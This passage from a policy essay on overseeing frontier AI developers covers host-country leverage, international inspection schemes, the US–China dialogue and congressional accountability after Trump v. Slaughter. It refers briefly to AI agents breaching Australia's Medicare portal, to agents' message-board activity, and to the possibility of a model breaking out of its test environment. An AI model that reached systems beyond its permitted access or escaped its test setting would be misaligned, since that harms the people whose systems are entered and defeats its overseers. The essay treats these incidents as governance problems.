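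Australia also hopes to attract training runs, which it thinks would give it more "access and influence" with developers. If models were trained in Australia, inspectors could visit the site and a court could order the machines shut down. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) notes OpenAI's part in a large data centre in Sydney, an asset that an Australian court could at least reach. But a government that has worked hard to win this investment may be slow to put it at risk.

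### Laws aimed at conduct abroad

A host country can also write its domestic law with foreign developers in mind. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, hoped for a "London Effect", in which companies adopt British rules worldwide. The name echoes legal scholar Anu Bradford's "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become global standards because companies find it cheaper to make one product for everyone. Rules on training are well suited to this, since developers are reluctant to train a separate model for each country. But the effect works through products, so it would do little to govern models that a company only uses internally. It also requires a law, and by September 2026 the British government had not introduced the bill.

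Where no product is on sale, Caputo and colleagues suggest that the law should cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. American courts have long applied antitrust law to foreign cartels on a similar theory. Such a clause might well cover a more serious version of the Medicare breach, since a developer can foresee that an agent with internet access may reach foreign websites. Caputo and colleagues want the power to be narrow and to be used directly only in emergencies.

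The host state would still need assets to seize. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in 2008, more than 300,000 British savers had money in it, and Iceland's authorities could not pay them all. The British government froze the bank's British assets under an anti-terrorism law. Freezing assets is the strongest action a host state can take, but it comes after the damage, and it works better against a bank with billions of pounds in London than against a developer whose most valuable property is a file in another country.

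### Relying on one another's checks

Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's approval instead of repeating the assessment. Caputo and colleagues recommend relying on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, and acknowledge that no state can build such a system alone. A host state can decide on its own to accept foreign certificates, but it needs a foreign regulator that has something to certify and is allowed to share the evidence. At present, recognition would work better between Britain and the EU than between either of them and the United States.

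A country that recognizes another country's safety reviews still needs its own experts, so that it can do a review itself if it needs to. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the European regulator stopped relying on the US Federal Aviation Administration's review and did its own, and it let the aircraft fly again about two months after the FAA did. It could do this because it had kept its own engineers.

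Governments can test models jointly without first taking on wider mutual obligations. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models together in late 2024, before such obligations existed, and a network of government institutes that includes Australia's has since run shared exercises. The developer has to agree to the testing unless a law compels it to take part. Its home state doesn't have to approve each test but can prevent one. For example, the June ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's Fable 5 could presumably have applied to British government testers as well as foreign customers.

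Models with published weights are an exception, because any state with enough computing power can test them without asking the developer. Many of the strongest are Chinese. Caputo and colleagues propose offering these models' developers free evaluations and safety certificates, which might persuade some to cooperate before release, when the results could still lead to changes.

### An international body

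Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would grow out of the network of testing institutes, agree safeguards at international summits, and later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. A second treaty would enforce the scheme. Only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, and a registry would identify each chip so that auditors could check its location.

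The attraction is that the agency would judge governments, while each government would still regulate its own companies. Aviation already works partly like this. An international organisation audits national regulators, and the United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator falls short of international standards.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a limited precedent for AI because it requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept full IAEA inspections but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI treaty on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based. Belfield's chip agreement has a similar weakness, because the United States has the most control over chips and is also the country whose regulation most needs certifying. The Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce the best chips,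 and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, so they could in theory put pressure on the United States, but both depend heavily on American protection.

Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let inspectors onto each other's missile sites. Those inspectors could count missiles. At a data centre, they could count chips and perhaps confirm that a large run was under way, but they would learn much less about what the AI agents running there were doing.

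| Option | Does it need the home state's consent? | Can it reach internal work? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | No, though the home state may retaliate | Yes, while the company wants to stay |
| Laws aimed at conduct abroad | Not to pass them, but usually to enforce them beyond local assets | On paper |
| Mutual recognition | Yes | Only if the home regulator examines it |
| Joint testing | Not always, but the home state can block it | Only if the developer allows it |
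| International body with inspections | Yes | Only as far as the treaty says |

A mid-sized country's most promising option is probably to agree with other host countries and the EU on a short list of conditions for market access. Requiring rapid incident reports and access for a shared team of evaluators would be a small enough burden for developers to accept, and would give the host countries some evidence of their own.

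### The US–China dialogue

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two states whose consent matters most, announced a formal dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

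The announced terms give little detail. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would sit at each end. Before the next meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be the most relevant part for companies, since it might make the two countries' tests more similar.

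Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement concerns what armies do, so it places no duty on developers. On the same trip Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which makes an inspection agency look very unlikely while he is president.

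The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government would need to know quickly that it wasn't a deliberate attack. But a government can only pass on what it knows. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have taken nearly two months to find the breach, and no federal law required it to tell the US government. The channel would work much better if both governments first made their own developers search for such incidents and report them. Each could do this without the other's consent.

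## Making oversight answer to elected bodies

A developer can report an incident to its government without voters, or even legislators, learning what officials did about it. In a democracy, those officials must ultimately answer to people whom voters can remove.

*Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Kaare Strøm, 2000) gives the usual account of the chain of delegation from voters to officials. A parliamentary system has a single chain, so each official has one superior. In a presidential system, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, and officials answer to both. An American official who tests AI models, for example, works for the president on a budget set by Congress.

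Strøm discussed four ways to control an agent: clear terms, careful selection, reporting and monitoring, and a third party who can block the agent's actions. Elected bodies don't select the managers of a frontier developer, so they have to rely more on the other three.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined what should happen at each link. Somebody must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. Publishing a safety report does not meet this definition, because nobody has to answer questions about it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer answered questions at the hearing in Sydney, but the committee could do little to him or his company beyond embarrassing them. Bovens would count bad publicity as a consequence, though a mild one.

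### Four chains and where they break

| Arrangement | Answers to | Main sanction | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force under the president | The president | He can replace its members | Congress has no settled place in it |
| Independent commission | Congress, the courts and now the president | The president can dismiss its members | He needs no reason to do so |
| EU AI Office | A commissioner, who answers to the European Parliament | Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission | The sanction is too drastic to use |
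| Private auditor | The developer that hired it | It can lose the client | No elected body is in it unless a law adds one |

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has the shortest chain of accountability, with only the president between it and the voters. But he created it by announcement, so no statute sets out what it must tell Congress. A committee can ask its head, Jay Clayton, to testify, and the White House can reply that advice to the president is privileged. A federal law opens many advisory groups' meetings to the public, but it exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, as this one appears to be. The Constitution also bars Trump from a third term, so voters who dislike what he does with the advice can only vote against his party.

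The European chain is longer. EU citizens elect the Parliament, which elects a Commission president proposed by national leaders and then approves the commissioners as a group. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answers for the AI Office. Members of the Parliament can question her and set up an inquiry, but they can't dismiss her without removing the entire Commission, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast. They have never done so, although the Commission led by Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 when removal looked likely. The Parliament seems unlikely to remove all 27 commissioners over a failure by the AI Office such as being slow to ask a developer for its logs.

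Under the White House Accord, a private auditor's findings go to a committee of the developer's board, which answers to shareholders. State laws make auditors slightly more accountable to voters, since California will be able to remove a bad auditor from its register. A legislature could go further by requiring auditors to send their full reports to a named agency and answer questions from a legislative committee.

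### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators have little time to inspect agencies. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that this matters less than it seems. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In a police patrol, legislators routinely examine a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. In a fire alarm system, they give citizens and interest groups the means to find out what the agency is doing, complain about it and go to court. Legislators then respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz thought members of Congress sensibly prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the monitoring, while legislators spend their time on problems that voters care about and get credit for fixing them.

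An alarm works only if somebody notices the harm, knows who caused it and is able to complain. Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems and disclosed it within five days. Australia didn't notice the intrusion into its Medicare portal, and nobody outside OpenAI could have complained about the agents' message board in May.

Alarms also give legislators a biased picture of the agency. A developer knows immediately when an overseer has been too strict, and employs lobbyists to say so. When an overseer has been too lenient, the people at risk usually have no idea. If *a* is the chance that an overly strict decision leads to a complaint and *b* is the chance that an overly lenient one does, and the agency makes equal numbers of both mistakes, the share of complaints about strictness is

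*a* / (*a* + *b*)

When *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, nine in ten complaints are that the agency is too strict. A committee that relied on complaints would keep pushing the agency to be more lenient until there was an accident.

Legislators can get better warning of problems by requiring developers to report incidents and protecting employees who speak up. They also need spot checks, which are quite good at showing whether an agency does its job, though poor at finding one bad transcript among 141,000. If an agency mishandles one case in ten, a reviewer who reads 20 closed cases at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. The sample should include cases in which officials decided to do nothing, since these are the least likely to produce a complaint.

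### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Many people who want a new American regulator also want it to be independent of the president. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, for example, proposes an independent AI safety agency, which according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* would have enforcement powers like the FDA's. Since 1935, independence had usually meant that a president could dismiss an agency's leaders only for a reason such as neglect of duty. (The FDA itself never had this protection.)

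The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most of what was left of that arrangement. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any fault. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the law protecting the commissioners was unconstitutional, and overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

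The majority based its reasoning on the chain of delegation. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted James Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that officers of every grade should depend on the president, and the president on the community. He also cited Alexander Hamilton's argument that sharing executive power among several people hides their faults. Woodrow Wilson later argued similarly that voters need one person to blame.

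The decision directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects it to reach dozens of commissions that issue binding rules, judge cases or sue in the government's name (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). A commission that licensed or fined AI developers would almost certainly be among them. The ruling also leaves open how far a president may directly remove junior officers and civil servants, which could eventually affect individual examiners.

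The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, the court sided with a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling upheld the governors' protection because of the Fed's distinct history, while Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. Either way, a new agency has no such history. Congress could copy the Fed's examination teams for AI, but it probably couldn't give the people who run them the same job security.

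The loss matters because presidents have strong interests in particular AI companies. Trump's government has punished Anthropic over the terms of a contract, and Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive. A regulator whom he could fire at will would find it hard to refuse a request to treat one developer gently and another harshly. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the decision would disrupt agencies that Congress had designed to use nonpartisan expertise, according to the ABA Journal.

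Independent experts can come to favour the industry they regulate. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to control the railways. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the commission had stayed independent of presidents only by relying on the railways' political support, and that in return it protected them from competition by lorries. AI specialists who had worked at developers and hoped to go back might favour them in the same way. They would also be deciding how much danger the whole population should accept, though this is not a technical question and nobody elected them to settle it.

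The court's argument is persuasive for that kind of choice, although voters also judge a president on hundreds of other matters. It is much weaker for findings of fact, such as whether a model broke out of its test environment. Those facts don't depend on who won the last election, but a president who can dismiss the examiner can influence what the examiner reports.

So it would make sense for an official whom the president can dismiss to issue the orders, and for a body that works for Congress to examine the evidence and report on it. The majority explicitly allowed Congress to set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is already such a body. Its head serves for 15 years,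 and only Congress can remove him. The weak point is access to companies, because executing a law against private parties counts as executive power under the ruling. A court might therefore object if the new body tried to compel a developer to open its logs. The body could instead examine what the executive agency had collected and ask a congressional committee to subpoena the rest.

Congress can also write procedures that slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service mentions a quorum, which stops a commission from acting with too few members, and a supermajority, which would usually require a vote from the minority party. Both could backfire. If a commission of five needs four members present, a president can shut it down by dismissing two. A shutdown would delay developers if they need a licence, but leave them unsupervised if they are free to proceed unless the commission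 objects. A safer procedure would require the agency's head to publish the examiners' conclusions alongside any decision to overrule them.

### What legislators may see

A committee can't judge an overseer whose work it isn't allowed to see. The overseer of a frontier developer would hold three kinds of secret, each kept for a different reason.

| Secret | Reason to keep it | Who could see it for the voters | What the public could get |
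|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' findings about safeguards | Attackers could use faults that the developer has not repaired | A committee in closed session and an audit office | The number of findings and how many are overdue |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Competitors could copy them | An audit office, and a committee when it needs them | Whether officials left out anything important |
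| Classified test results | They may reveal weapons knowledge or intelligence sources | Members and staff with security clearance | Whether the developer passed, and when |

Bank supervisors also keep ratings secret because publishing a bad one could start a run and bring down a bank that might have recovered. For this reason, Silicon Valley Bank's customers did not know about its 31 unresolved findings until it had failed. An AI developer has no depositors who could all withdraw their money in a day. A bad rating might lower its share price, but so might bad sales figures. A legislature that copies bank supervision could therefore leave out some of the confidentiality and require the AI supervisor to publish each developer's overall rating.

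American freedom-of-information law lets agencies keep bank examinations and trade secrets from the public, but agencies cannot use these exemptions to withhold information from Congress. Developers have some reason to worry that members of Congress could reveal their secrets. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in their legislative work, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, aloud at a subcommittee meeting.

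Closed committees reduce the risk of leaks, but they work badly when the executive controls what they publish. In October 2019, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members are parliamentarians, sent the prime minister a report on Russian interference. The committee needed his clearance to publish it and had to wait until July 2020, after a general election. A law that creates a closed committee on AI should set a deadline for removing secrets from its reports and let the committee say publicly when it disagrees with a removal, as METR can at Anthropic.

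Secrecy can also divide a subject among committees so that none hears all of it. When House committees prepared to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 1 December about advanced chips that may have reached China, the Republican majority dropped the Intelligence Committee from the session and said that committee would hold a separate one on classified matters. According to International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026), a Democratic spokesperson replied that the chairman had not formally requested a classified interview. The concern about disclosing secrets was reasonable, but members in the first session could not ask about the intelligence, and the second session might never take place.

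Since 1978, the US Government Accountability Office has been able to read bank regulators' examination files and report to Congress on how well the regulators do their job, without publicly naming any bank that is still open. The same arrangement would suit AI, because auditors could check how long an agency took to follow up its findings without access to the model weights or the details of the training methods.

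Summaries reveal less than any other form of reporting and are the easiest to make useless. California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to report to the legislature and governor every year from 2027 on the incidents that developers have disclosed, without identifying the companies. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may guess which one was involved, and officials may respond by making the summary too vague to be informative. Including a few simple figures would prevent this, such as the number of incidents, the longest delay before a developer noticed one, and the number of requests for information that developers refused.

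### Congress after the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Investigations don't need the president's signature, so Democrats can expect to achieve more through them than through legislation, at least at first.

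The chair of the House Oversight Committee only has to consult the senior member of the other party before issuing a subpoena, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Making the executive branch obey is harder. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) reports that the White House counsel has warned the expected chair, Robert Garcia, that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality". In the last long case of this kind, over Trump's former counsel Don McGahn, two years passed between the subpoena in April 2019 and his testimony in June 2021. If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it would double about six times during such a dispute. Companies comply more readily because they have customers and investors to reassure, but if one refuses, the Justice Department, which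 answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute.

It is less clear that Congress will investigate the right things. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects members' promises in their own words. Of the ten latest entries on 1 December, eight concerned Huang and Nvidia, one concerned Google's treatment of schools, and one concerned the Department of Homeland Security's use of surveillance technology. None was about how a developer tests or controls its models. The Nvidia affair deserves an inquiry, but it also shows Congress responding to the loudest alarm. Lau and colleagues report that some outside groups want committees to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, which would be closer to patrol-style oversight.

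No single congressional committee is responsible for overseeing frontier AI developers. The House committee on homeland security has the AI Kill Switch Act, the science committee has a bill to make CAISI permanent in law, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. The House Judiciary Committee oversees the FTC and has a subcommittee with AI in its name, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). A developer could spend a lot of time answering all of these committees without any of them getting a complete account.

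A select committee on AI might solve this. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule one out, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said where he stands. The House would normally decide this in the rules it adopts in January. House select committees usually can't send bills to the floor and expire with each Congress unless members renew them, so even if one on AI investigated well, it could still have to persuade the existing committees to act.

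Congress set up a stronger form of oversight for atomic energy. The 1946 law that established the Atomic Energy Commission also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee could write bills and hold closed hearings. Its members and staff came to know the subject extremely well, but they also became some of nuclear power's keenest promoters. Congress stripped the committee of its powers in 1977 and divided its work among ordinary committees. The right to current information is worth copying for AI, but not the three-decade monopoly given to one committee. Rotating members regularly would be a simple precaution.

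More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to respond quickly to incidents by drawing on their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it will depend on what its contacts choose to tell it.

Industry money can weaken the first link of the chain, between voters and legislators. In 2025 Jeffries set up a Democratic commission, led by five House members, to develop expertise on AI (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission AI and Innovation*, 2025). Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that all five had unusually large support from donors linked to the industry. One industry-backed fund, Leading the Future, spent more than $8 million in a primary against Alex Bores, who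 wrote New York's RAISE Act. Donations don't prove that anybody's vote can be bought, and one of the five, Ted Lieu, sponsors the Kill Switch Act. But legislators who watched that primary know that supporting strict oversight might bring heavy industry spending against them.

### Who would read the reports

Access to information does little for legislators who can't interpret it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a secret briefing on a new surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney afterwards that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not properly evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which the rules prohibited. A closed briefing on a frontier model would leave most members in the same position.

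At a House discussion in April, Representative Maxwell Frost said, "I don't have faith in this institution" to put sensible limits on AI, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Samuel Hammond, who trains congressional staff in AI policy at a conservative think tank, hears from people whose only instruction is that their boss wants to do something about AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that briefings sponsored by AI companies fill much of that gap. It estimates that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $48.5 million on lobbying last year, though Meta and Google lobby on much else besides AI.

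The Congressional Research Service wants to hire AI experts, but they would help the service use AI rather than help committees question the companies that develop it. The service tested six AI models on summaries of about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the results met its standards. It has asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and AI developers, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*.

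A well-informed legislator can still do a lot. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, asked Trump's science adviser at a hearing in July whether CAISI had enough money. The adviser agreed that it could use more. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million for the third year running, that a pending bill would double that, and that Obernolte thinks it will need about $100 million. The exchange meets Bovens's definition of accountability because an official explained himself to a legislator who questioned him and could act on the answer.

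On 29 October Obernolte and four Democrats introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, nobody called the office "not useful", according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. But its reports often took more than a year, which would be far too slow for frontier AI. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* says the new office would have to answer any member's or committee's request for technical help within 14 days. It could borrow experts from universities and industry for up to a year, with precautions against conflicts of interest. Members of both parties would approve its longer studies, which it would publish.

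Reviving Congress's technology expertise office is probably the cheapest improvement available, and every other form of reporting to Congress depends on having someone there who can understand the reports. Similar bills have failed since 2019. The latest one specifies no funding, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* gives the most recent funding request as $6 million, about what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying last year. The old office cost about $22 million a year when it closed, not adjusted for three decades of inflation.
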